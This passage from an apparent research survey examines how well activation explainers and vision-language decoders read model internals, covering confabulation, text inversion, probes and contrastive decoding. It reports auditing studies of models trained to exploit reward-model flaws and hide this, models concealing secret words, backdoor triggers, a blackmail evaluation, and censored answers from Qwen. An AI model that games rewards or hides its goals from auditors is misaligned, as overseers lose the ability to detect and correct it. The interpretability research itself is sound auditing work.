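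The missing-information test compares activations from identical words in different contexts. One version of a problem says that a swimming pool is 25 meters long and 10 meters wide, while the other gives its floor area of 250 square meters instead. The researchers collected Qwen's responses to 25 such pairs and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in responses to both versions. They asked the oracle about the activations from each phrase in each context.

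The oracle gave the same verdict on the complete and incomplete problems in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems, so the rate for incomplete ones must have been between 57% and 61%. Its reports on the incomplete problems are therefore not good evidence that it detected the gaps, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

The test assumes that Qwen's internal state differs between the two contexts. If Qwen didn't detect that the dimensions were missing, its activations might have been nearly the same in both, and the oracle would have had no difference to find. Training a simple classifier on the same activations would help settle whether they differ. Even so, the oracle reports a gap in 59% of complete problems, so it is clearly guessing some of the time.

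### Leading questions and invented quotations

A question can strengthen a prior by suggesting what kind of answer to give. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own oracles on transcripts in which a model may have held back for safety reasons, using questions such as "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Such a question presupposes a reason, and for the transcript about electronic locks, the oracle invented one, saying that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds. Small wording changes, such as asking whether the assistant had answered "out of ethical concern", changed scores by up to about 10%.

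The researchers therefore give more weight to details that an explainer produces without being asked about them. If they had asked an oracle whether Claude thought a user was Russian, it could have output "yes" because that was a plausible answer to the question. The NLA's explanation mentioned Russian without any such hint.

An NLA still has a prior about what an explanation should contain, including quotations. Zhang and Turner give the example of a text about gym training that breaks off at "with a manual exer". Their NLA correctly identified the topic as exercise and the last token as "exer". But it also quoted a sentence about combining "lower body strength with upper body activities requiring a lengthy exer", which isn't in the text. The topic and the last token would be enough for a language model to generate such a sentence.

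The NLA may have learned to fill in what it does not see before reinforcement learning began. Claude wrote the summaries for the initial supervised training with the source text in front of it, so it could quote accurately. The verbalizer had to produce the same kind of summary from a single activation. If the activation doesn't determine a quotation's exact words, the verbalizer can at best write likely ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompt for the summaries, which asked Claude to imagine a model's thoughts, "deliberately leads the witness".

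Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs' false-claim rate stayed flat, and they take this as a sign that reinforcement learning is less likely to be a direct cause of the false claims. This argument is weaker for the open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, because their false-claim rate rose.

### Text inversion

An explainer can also give a correct answer through text inversion, which means recovering the words near an activation and paraphrasing them, without reading anything about what the model is doing. For example, a passage might mention modular arithmetic just before the model changes its approach, and an oracle might answer that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle could have recovered the topic from the activation and guessed the uncertainty. The released oracles were trained heavily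 on recovering nearby text, since about 600,000 of their million training examples involve predicting nearby words.

Too much training on reproducing text can stop a decoder from doing other tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some decoders to reproduce the text before an activation and then taught them to answer questions. On one test, the decoders that had seen two or three million reproduction examples ignored the question and tried to write out the preceding text. NLAs also sometimes quote the source text word for word, but they can't quote all of a long text because their explanations are limited to fewer than 500 tokens.

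Four controls help to distinguish reading an activation from guessing or text inversion:

| Control | What the researcher does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | Asks the explainer the same question without an activation | It still gives the right answer |
| Text only | Gives an ordinary language model the text instead of the activation | It does as well as the explainer |
| Swapped activation | Replaces the activation with one from another text | The answer stays the same |
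| Edited upstream text | Changes earlier text but takes the activation from the same words | The answer stays the same, or only repeats newly added words |

The no-activation control is the closest equivalent to a blind baseline in captioning. None of these warning signs proves that an explainer ignored the activation. For instance, if a text-only model does equally well, the explainer may still have read the answer from the activation, but its score doesn't show that it did.

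Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, applied the text-only control to a test that earlier studies had used to support such methods. In this test, the explainer gets activations from a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and it has to name the country's currency. On Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder trained on LatentQA averaged 64% over six categories of fact, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same Llama model also got 64% when given only the text and the question. On Ministral-8B, the text-only score was 68% and the trained decoder's was 61%.

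Li and colleagues also showed that text inversion would be enough to get these scores. They trained a separate model to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstruction and the question. This method also averaged 64%. The trained decoder may have used the activations in some other way, but it didn't need to do so to get its score.

### Why a model backtracks

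*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tests oracles on a question where the nearby text should be less helpful. The researchers collected 2,000 transcripts of Qwen3-32B solving arithmetic problems and used a judge model to find about 2,300 points where Qwen reconsidered. They picked points where the reason wasn't obvious from the text just before them. In one case, the oracle received only the activations over "-4006." and was asked why Qwen was about to reconsider.

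About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. The researchers removed the cases where a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%, or roughly 100 data points. This filter may have been too strict, because the oracle could have read some of the guessable answers from the activations.

In a separate comparison, a language model that saw only the words at the chosen positions got none of 181 questions right. When it also saw the user's prompt, it got 51 right. The oracle beat both scores, so the activations it received contained more information than the words at those positions. But much of that extra information could still have been other text from the transcript.

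To find out, the researchers introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and again took activations from the same words. Many edits made the model stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason, which left 15 edited transcripts. In one, the model originally used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, but after the edit it checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed to match. The activations came from the tokens ". Wait," both times, but in the edited version the phrase "units digit" appeared just before them. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword that appeared just before the tokens the activations came from.

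The oracle read something from these activations, since the words they came from were identical. But the experiment doesn't show that the oracle could read the model's reason for backtracking. A nearby keyword can be the correct reason, so repeating it isn't always a failure. A better test would use cases where the nearby keyword and the real reason differ.

### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

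An explainer's prior also contains facts about the world. The explainer can answer a question from these facts even when the activation contributes nothing, and the answer may well be right.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested an oracle on topics that the Chinese government censors. Qwen3-32B has learned facts about Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs but often withholds them or gives false answers. The oracle, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen that had learned the same facts, appeared to reveal what Qwen withheld. But an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well on most prompts, and sometimes better. On the Tiananmen and Falun Gong prompts, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. The fine-tuning seems to have weakened the oracle's censorship, so it could state these facts without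 reading them from the activations.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues taught target models facts about made-up people, such as their home countries and favorite foods. In the first version of this dataset, PersonaQA, the facts fit the stereotypes associated with a person's name. The second shuffles the facts among the people, and the third uses invented names and invented facts. The decoders had trained on none of them. These are the average accuracies over six attributes for Llama-3.1-8B:

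| Facts taught to the target model | Decoder trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Shuffled | 4% | 12% | 1% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In principle, shuffling the facts made them no harder for the target model to store, but it made them much harder to guess from a name. The trained decoder's accuracy fell by almost nine-tenths. Patchscopes did better on the shuffled facts, probably because it produces one answer for each layer and gets credit if any of them is right. As with the fridge, the usual association prevailed, and the decoders' answers for the shuffled model matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts that model had learned.

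Li and colleagues next trained a decoder on invented people and facts before training it to read activations. Its average accuracy was about 24% on a target model that had learned such facts and about 27% on an ordinary Llama model that had not. Patchscopes averaged 35% and 37% on the same two models. Neither method was more accurate when the target model had learned the facts.

Li and colleagues argue that a faithful decoder should have scored zero on the ordinary Llama model. This standard is a little too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a decoder guessing among those values would get at least 10% right. Still, several scores were well above 10%, including the trained decoder's 45% on favorite foods. The experiments used only 8-billion-parameter models and didn't include activation oracles or NLAs, so other explainers might depend less on knowledge stored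 in their own weights.

The problem can arise even when an explainer is useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models (systems that score a model's answers during training) and to hide this. The Claude model had learned about the flaws from a fictional University of Oxford paper. The NLA's explanations sometimes mentioned the Oxford paper, although it was not in the NLA's training texts. An AI agent using the NLA could find the source of the model's behavior without seeing the model's training data.

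But the NLA had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had the Oxford paper's contents in its weights. An auditor who wants to know what the model has learned may not care whether the name came from the weights or the activation, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned some of the individual flaws but not reward models. If the mentions came only from the NLA's own weights, the choice of layer probably wouldn't have mattered so much. This suggests that the activation at least prompted the NLA to mention what was already in its weights.

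### Evidence that explainers do read activations

The clearest success in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* is a steering experiment. The researchers added a vector for the concept "pirate" to the target model's activations, at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.15, the target model's output was nearly identical to its normal output, and the oracle detected a change that a language model reading the text did not. By 0.5, the change was also obvious in the text. At 1.0, the target model wrote only a string of fours, and the oracle's answers were blank.

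Text inversion can't easily explain the result at 0.15, because the text had barely changed. But the experiment used only one concept, and acting like a pirate is the sort of instruction that appears in an oracle's training data. A vector that researchers add may also be easier to detect than anything the model represents on its own.

The same oracles did fairly well when they could choose from a list. Given four possible reasons for a change in the model's reasoning, an oracle picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at that point. The test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The secret-word experiment by Karvonen and colleagues is more persuasive, because the words weren't in the prompts and the oracle hadn't been trained on which word each model was hiding.

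The pairs of similar texts in *Understanding Confabulation*, such as the two about who lent the book, work as a swapped-activation control for NLAs, because the judge may get the explanation of either text. After the initial supervised stage, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable when the judge got the right explanation as when it got the wrong one. This ratio rose to between three and eleven within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. If the explanations came from the prior alone, swapping them would make no difference on average. The control doesn't rule out text inversion, though, because the source text states who lent the book.

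Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations can be more useful than the text. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or NLA explanations of four to eight activations from random points in the text, then asked it to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Across 32 wordings of each question, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the explanations. This would be surprising if the explanations only repeated parts of the text.

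Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. For example, the verbalizer could have inferred a book's period from its style even if the target model hadn't. The result shows that the NLA added something useful, but not that the target model had already inferred the answer.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests more strictly whether explainers add anything to the text. A predictor model reads a transcript and estimates the probability that a claim about the target model is true, such as that it would behave differently if someone edited the prompt. In one condition the predictor has only the transcript, and in the others it can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks activations into labeled features). According to Bazzani and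 Mossing, several such tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the effects of prompt edits. The activations may lack this information, or the tools may fail to read it.

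## Information missing from the vectors and information the decoder fails to read

When a decoder gets a detail wrong, the vectors may have lacked the right answer, or the decoder may have failed to state an answer they contained. Dingeto calls the first a storage gap and the second a readout gap. The output looks the same either way. If an explainer names Steve Martin as the host of a ceremony that Carl Reiner hosted, the activation may or may not have contained Reiner's name.

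Better training can help the decoder read information that it misses in an activation. If the activation lacks the information, such as a name, training can at best teach the decoder to leave it out. A researcher who wants the name then needs a different activation, several activations, or a target model that stores more. Similarly, a captioning system needs a better vision encoder or connector if the image vectors lack information, and a decoder that makes better use of the vectors if the information is already there.

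Information missing from an activation isn't always a fault in activation explanation, because the explanation describes the activation itself. If the activation represents an awards ceremony and nothing more specific, "an award ceremony was held" is a complete description. In image captioning, a bench that the encoder loses is still in the photo being described.

### What a linear probe can establish

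Researchers usually test for storage with a probe, a small model that predicts one property from the vectors. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(W · h + b)

where h is the vector, W and b are learned numbers, and g turns the result into a probability or a choice between labels. To test for the language of a text, for example, a researcher collects activations from texts in several languages, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy on the new texts shows that a simple weighted sum can extract the language from the activations. A probe can choose only among its labels and has no language prior, so it has much less room than an explainer to invent things.

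Low probe accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each +1 or −1, and a review is positive if they match and negative if they differ. The activation fully determines the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes information that is present from information that is linearly decodable. A more flexible probe could solve this example by multiplying the two numbers, but if it is flexible enough, it may also compute answers that the model never computed.

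A probe can also fail because of how researchers prepare its input. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that pooling many vectors into one can hide which property belongs to which object. The probe may also be out of date. When Dingeto kept training a small model, the accuracy of probes fitted to the earlier version fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. An affine map between the old and new activations restored their accuracy, so the new activations still contained the information.

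High probe accuracy can also be misleading. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five secret words. Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from conversations on unrelated topics. But Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that a probe could have learned to recognize the copy instead, because activations from the same copies appeared in both the training and test data. Even when a probe finds the right information, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

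### Images that an encoder confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) makes the best-known case that the vectors used in captioning are missing information. Most open vision-language models of the time used CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. The researchers looked for pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, clearly separates (below 0.6). For 150 such pairs, they wrote questions about the visible difference, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?"

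People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. This could happen if a model can't tell the images apart, because giving the same answer for both earns no credit.

Larger CLIP-type encoders trained on more data improved on only two of nine kinds of visual detail, color and the state of objects. The other seven, including orientation and counting, stayed hard. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Mixing DINOv2's features into a LLaVA model improved its answers about visual details until DINOv2 supplied about three-quarters of the mix, but it also made the model worse at following instructions.

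These results suggest that the encoder was a bottleneck, but high similarity doesn't prove that the difference between two images is missing from their vectors. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so the vectors could still differ in a small but readable way. CLIP's similarity score also compares one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA receives a vector for every patch. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that CLIP's features still gave the decoder semantic information it could use directly. When they limited how much the visual vectors could draw on one another, the decoder largely made up for the loss.

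### Visual evidence that goes unused

Probing several parts of a model can show where information becomes hard to access. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the results of probes on the encoder, the connector and the decoder's output. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict the coordinates of objects in charts. The probes were 100% accurate on the vision encoders of all three models tested, but less accurate on the layers of the language models. The encoders had stored the positions, so the problem must arise later in the model.

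Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors come from each gap in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photos. Their probe uses the logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to a vector from an earlier layer and ranks every token in the vocabulary. If the question is about a red traffic light, the probe checks whether "red" ranks above other colors at the patches that show the light. The image comes before the question in these models, so the visual vectors can't contain information from the question.

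The probe found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for false detections, Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the objects and measured how often the probe then found nothing. They assume that it finds nothing at least this often when the evidence is really missing. For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the original errors, and the published bound implies a figure of about 69% for the noisy images. Missing evidence can then explain at most

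0.156 / 0.69 ≈ 0.225

or 22.5% of the errors, which leaves at least 77.5% as readout failures. The corresponding minimum for Qwen is 61.0%.

The researchers then increased the model's attention to the object in question. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the supposed readout failures remained, even though the researchers had specified where the model should look. The results don't contradict *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which found color to be one of the easier kinds of detail for CLIP. Errors about orientation or counting could more often be storage failures.

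*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It examined 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL hardly reacted to changes in the image. Probes on the vision encoders of six models could tell the changed images from the originals with 72% to 79% accuracy. This was 66 to 71 points higher than the share of answers that changed, so no model changed its answer on more than about 13% of the samples. This comparison overstates the gap, because a probe that guesses between two labels is right about half the time, while a model that ignores the image never changes its answer. Detecting that an image has changed is also easier than extracting the fact that a question asks for.

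The logit lens can also track unused information while a model writes a caption. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, had GPT-4o list things visible in 500 MSCOCO photos but missing from a model's descriptions. Words for these things ranked around 5,000th in a vocabulary of 32,000. As the description grew, words for things in the photo sank in the ranking and hallucinated words rose.

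A rank of 5,000 puts a word in the top sixth of the vocabulary, which suggests that the model had detected the object, but the word is still far from being the next one generated. This is partly because the average includes positions where a noun would be ungrammatical. Li and colleagues also found that words with visual content ranked highest in the layers just before the final one, while the final layer favored words like "this" and "a". Their method, VISTA, strengthens the image's influence on the hidden states and adds predictions from these earlier layers. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRₛ from 46.4% to 20.4%, so at least some of the hallucinations could be avoided without a better encoder.

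### Gist, details and hidden words in activations

For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, information missing from the activations seems to be a larger problem than information the decoder fails to read. Dingeto trained probes on the activations the NLA receives and scaled their accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and a perfect probe scores 100%. The probes scored about 18% on the gist of a text and about 6% on specific facts. Averaging the activations across a text raised the gist score to as much as 50%. The score for specific facts stayed about the same at every position and in every layer tested from 16 to 27.

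Dingeto also took 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token and looked for that token with the logit lens. The token was among the top 50 in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA uses and in 10.1% near the last layer. A trained linear probe found the value about 5% of the time at either depth. Taking activations from a later layer might therefore recover a few missed details, but both methods missed most of them at both depths. The activations could still encode these details in a nonlinear form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that NLAs could in principle access such information, although there is little evidence that this NLA does so, given its many false details.

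The readout gap is clearer in Dingeto's made-up stories. One set is set in a marketplace and has five slots: the customer, the shop, the item, the payment and the outcome. Probes could recover some slots 55% to 72% of the time, but the NLA stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Random guessing would give 5% to 10%, so the NLA conveyed some of the information but left out much of it. The NLA also filled in the payment and the outcome, which came later in the text than the activation, and was right no more often than chance.

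Activation oracles can also fail to read information that is present in the activations, and extra training can cause this failure. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle trained on activations from a model with a secret word to become especially good at finding that word, but it got worse. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the unmodified Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same word.

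Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, and the logit lens showed that their middle-to-late layers suppressed it. The secret was present throughout these oracles' training, so they may have learned to treat it as background. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, on which every oracle did worse.

Ordinary language models also fail to state information that probes can extract from them. *Structured but Silent* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to label 920 queries by the capabilities needed to answer them, with three labels per query. In 29.6% of cases, a probe got all three labels right and the model's written answer didn't. The reverse happened in only 3.6%. The comparison favors the probe, though, because it was trained on labeled examples while the model saw only four in its prompt. Those four may not have shown clearly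 how the researchers distinguished the labels, which could explain some of the difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that the model can't put some information into words at all. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a certain trigger sets off. A model might be unable to name the trigger even if other methods can detect it. An NLA that starts as a copy of this model could have the same limitation.

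Some readout gaps have simpler remedies. When Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength at which they added activations to an oracle, its hallucination score improved from 79% to 85%. The activations contained the same information as before, so the oracle must have made better use of it. Oracles that the team trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

### Layers, positions and windows

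An explainer may omit something only because the researcher took the activation from the wrong layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. Bauer and colleagues tried more layers of Qwen3-8B and got the best results at layer 22, about 62% of the way through. Supplying activations from layers 21 to 25 together helped further, especially on tasks that compare two versions of a model, but it slowed training, and most of the benefit came from choosing a good single layer.

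The best layer to read from depends on the kind of information. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), information about the outlines of objects built up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. Veikherman and colleagues found that an object's material was already easy to detect in Qwen's early layers, but its color became easy to detect only near the end.

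Depth also seems to explain why only one of the two NLAs for the Claude model that exploits reward-model flaws produced explanations mentioning reward models. That NLA used a layer just before the model's midpoint, and its explanations mentioned reward models even on some generic prompts, such as "What is your hidden goal?" The other used a layer two-thirds of the way through. Previous research using a different method also found features for reward-model bias at the earlier layer but not at later ones. The later NLA's vectors therefore probably contained less information about reward models, rather than its decoder being worse at reading them. An auditor who used only that NLA could have missed the idea connecting the model's odd habits.

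The token position being explained matters at least as much. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated 4.7 million explanations, one for every token position in their transcripts. A judge decided whether each explanation was about the threat under investigation, such as a prompt injection (an instruction planted in a text to hijack the model). On three of the four datasets, only 1% to 30% of the explanations were about the threat. Explanations taken from inside a planted instruction were 13 to 66 times as likely to mention that instruction as those from the surrounding text.

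The same study used models that conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions, although they were trained only on the original models. In prompts with identical wording, they named the model's own secret at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's secret at no more than 2.8%, so they must have got the word from the activations. But they missed it at most positions, so an auditor who checked only one position would probably conclude that the model had no secret.

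Auditors don't have to explain every position. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple model to rank positions using the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the formatting before the reply. On three datasets, explaining only the top-ranked 5% of positions preserved at least 95.8% of the success rate achieved by explaining all of them. An audit counted as successful if at least one explanation mentioned the threat. When three such explanations were required, the share preserved for the secret-word models fell from 95.8% to 56.8%. This drop matters because repetition is one of the few signs that a claim is reliable.

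In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's explanations of the tokens right next to these statements didn't mention this suspicion. It isn't clear whether the activations at those tokens lacked the suspicion or the NLA failed to report it.

Several activations together can contain what no single one does. In the test of why a model is about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle's score rose steadily between one activation and fifty:

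| Tokens in the window | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 2.10 |

With 20 tokens, the oracle did about as well as Qwen3-8B given the full text, and with 50 it did better. Bauer and colleagues think the reasons for a change of mind are spread over dozens or hundreds of tokens. A larger window also gives the oracle more words to recover, so text inversion may account for some of the gain. Even at 50 tokens, the average score was well under half the maximum.

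### Training the target model to keep details readable

If the information is missing from every layer and position, the only option left is to change the target model. Dingeto's method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), does this during the target model's own training. It attaches small linear predictors, called heads, to one of the model's layers. The heads have to predict chosen facts about the text from the activation, and the model trains to minimize

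L = L_LM + w · L_heads

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is the heads' prediction error, and w is the weight on that error. Training doesn't normally reward a language model for keeping a character's location readable once the location stops helping to predict the text, but with RECAP the loss rises if the location becomes unreadable.

Dingeto trained the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions, but this made the problem worse. A reconstruction preserves only part of an activation, so the model can get closer to it by discarding the rest. Newly trained probes confirmed that the information was gone. RECAP avoids this because the heads' targets come from the text.

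On the made-up stories, RECAP let new probes recover all the chosen content and newly trained NLAs state it correctly nearly every time, without private codes. In the story about Mia, the explanation now correctly placed her in a forest with a compass. It still had her finding an acorn instead of a bead, because the story's ending came after the activation.

The cost is a small increase in L_LM, measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, since e^(−0.01) is about 0.99. The stories cost 0.001 nats. Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M with heads that predict which of a set of common content words appeared in the recent text:

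| Chosen words | Loss for the heads | w | Cost in nats | AUC of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The balanced loss gives more weight to the words that do appear. Most words are absent from any given passage, so a head can do well under the plain loss by always predicting "absent". This happened with 512 words, and new probes could not read the words any better than before. For 64 words with the balanced loss, the 95% interval for the increase in token-prediction loss runs from −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so there may be no increase. For 512 words, the average probability of the correct token falls substantially, by 13% to 18%.

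RECAP made the words readable to a probe, but the explanations improved only partly because the decoder still failed to read many of them. When an NLA was trained on the RECAP version of Pythia, 44% of the words it stated were correct, compared with 6% for the ordinary version. It also mentioned 29% of the chosen words that were present, up from 7%. Stronger versions of the NLA reached up to 63% accuracy, but a probe that found the same share of the words was about 80% accurate. In one redesigned NLA, a probe could recover the words from the hidden state just before the text began, yet the text was no more accurate. A larger decoder and a direct reward for true statements didn't help either.

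RECAP also has to stay in use during further fine-tuning. When Dingeto fine-tuned the model without the heads, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but applying the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it. The method can't be added to a finished model without more training. Dingeto tested it only on Pythia-160M and the even smaller story models, often with a single run per setting.

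RECAP's main limitation for auditing is that someone has to choose in advance what content the model should store. Probes for the next 64 most common words, which the heads hadn't been trained on, caught false claims no better than probes on an ordinary model. Auditors often want to find things they didn't think to list, such as Claude's fixation on Russian. The model also may not use the content RECAP makes it store. When Dingeto altered that content in the activations, the model's behavior barely changed, so an explanation could report the content correctly and still reveal little about why the model acted as it did.

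## Contrastive decoding and other ways to weaken the prior during generation

In the kitchen example, the image vectors favored "toaster", but the language prior favored "fridge" more strongly, so the caption was wrong. When the right word already has a fair share of the probability, a different way of picking words might fix the error without retraining. Contrastive decoding, the best-known method of this kind, runs the model a second time on a damaged input and favors words that depend on the original. It has scored well on captioning tests, but two studies attribute most of the gains to other causes. Anyone who tries it on activation explainers would have to rule out the same causes.

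### Subtracting the run with a noisy image

Leng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, add heavy random noise to the image and run the model on both versions at every step. Each run gives every word a logit, the score that the model then converts into a probability. If v is the image, v′ the noisy copy and t the text so far, visual contrastive decoding (VCD) gives word w the score

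score(w) = (1 + α) · logit(w | t, v) − α · logit(w | t, v′)

where α, usually 1, sets the strength of the contrast. Noise is supposed to remove the visual evidence and leave the prior, so words that only the prior supports should lose ground. Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a black banana. With the clear photo, "black" beats "yellow" by 5.45 logits. With the noisy one, "yellow" leads by 2.17. The model had the color right from the start, so the example shows that noise strengthens the prior, not that the contrast corrects an error.

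The formula doesn't actually remove the prior. If the noisy run reflected the prior alone, Bayes' rule would give

P_new(w) ∝ P(w | t) · P(v | w, t)^(1 + α)

With α = 1, the prior still counts once and the visual evidence counts twice. In the kitchen example with vectors that fit "toaster" three times as well as "fridge", the odds of "fridge" over "toaster" drop from 3:1 to 1:1.

The subtraction can also promote absurd words, because a tiny probability in the noisy run can produce a large ratio. VCD therefore has a plausibility constraint. It discards every word whose probability with the clear image is less than β times that of the top word, with β usually 0.1. Here is an invented example with α = 1, where a word's new weight is its first probability squared, divided by its second:

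| Word | Clear photo | Noisy photo | Contrast only | Contrast and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 60% | 84.9% | 24% | 31% |
| toaster | 38% | 15.0% | 54% | 69% |
| kayak | 2% | 0.1% | 22% | removed |

The contrast moves "toaster" into first place but also makes "kayak" eleven times as likely. The constraint removes "kayak" because its probability of 2% is below the 6% cutoff.

On POPE's random MSCOCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%. Leng and colleagues compared it with sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability, rather than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word. Their precision and recall figures imply that on the adversarial questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of answering "yes" about absent objects from about 15% to 22%, but lowered InstructBLIP's from about 27% to 20%.

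### M3ID and contrast inside attention

M3ID, the method from Favero and colleagues, leaves the image out of the second run entirely. Because the image's influence fades as a caption grows, the contrast grows too. At token number t, M3ID adds the difference between the two runs' log probabilities, multiplied by

e^(λt) − 1

With λ = 0.02, this factor is 0.2 at the 10th token, 1.7 at the 50th and 6.4 at the 100th. M3ID skips the correction when the model is confident about the next word, which protects obvious words such as "of".

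For LLaVA-13B, M3ID lowered CHAIRᵢ from 7.4% to 5.5%, while the share of the image's objects that the captions mentioned fell only from 55.2% to 54.0%. A contrast of constant strength lowered CHAIRᵢ only to 6.5%. When the correction was too strong (λ = 0.1), the 7-billion-parameter model's coverage dropped from 53.5% to 45.5%, and its CHAIRᵢ fell only from 8.0% to 7.2%. Favero and colleagues give the example of a man walking a dog on a leash, where the caption may leave out the man because the text alone already makes him likely.

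Other methods apply the contrast inside the network. In an attention layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, including image tokens. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026) computes this mixture with and without the image tokens in a single run of the model. It removes the part of the difference that points in the same direction as the text-only mixture, then adds a multiple of the rest.

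The comparison uses greedy decoding throughout. With captions of up to 128 tokens, the method lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRₛ from 56.2% to 21.0%, compared with 55.0% for VCD, 31.0% for VISTA and 25.6% for PAI, which also strengthens attention to the image. F1 rose from 70.6% to 74.4%, so the captions didn't improve just by naming fewer objects. On POPE, however, the share of present objects that the model recognized fell from 89% to 80%.

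### More "yes" answers and less random sampling

When Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 only VCD's noisy images, its share of "yes" answers on the random MSCOCO questions fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. If noise brought out hallucinations, the model should have confirmed more absent objects. VCD subtracts the noisy run's output, which leans toward "no", and this pushes the final answer toward "yes" whatever the image contains.

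This explains why VCD helped on those questions, where the model had answered "yes" too rarely, but hurt on adversarial questions about images from GQA, another collection, where it already answered "yes" too often.

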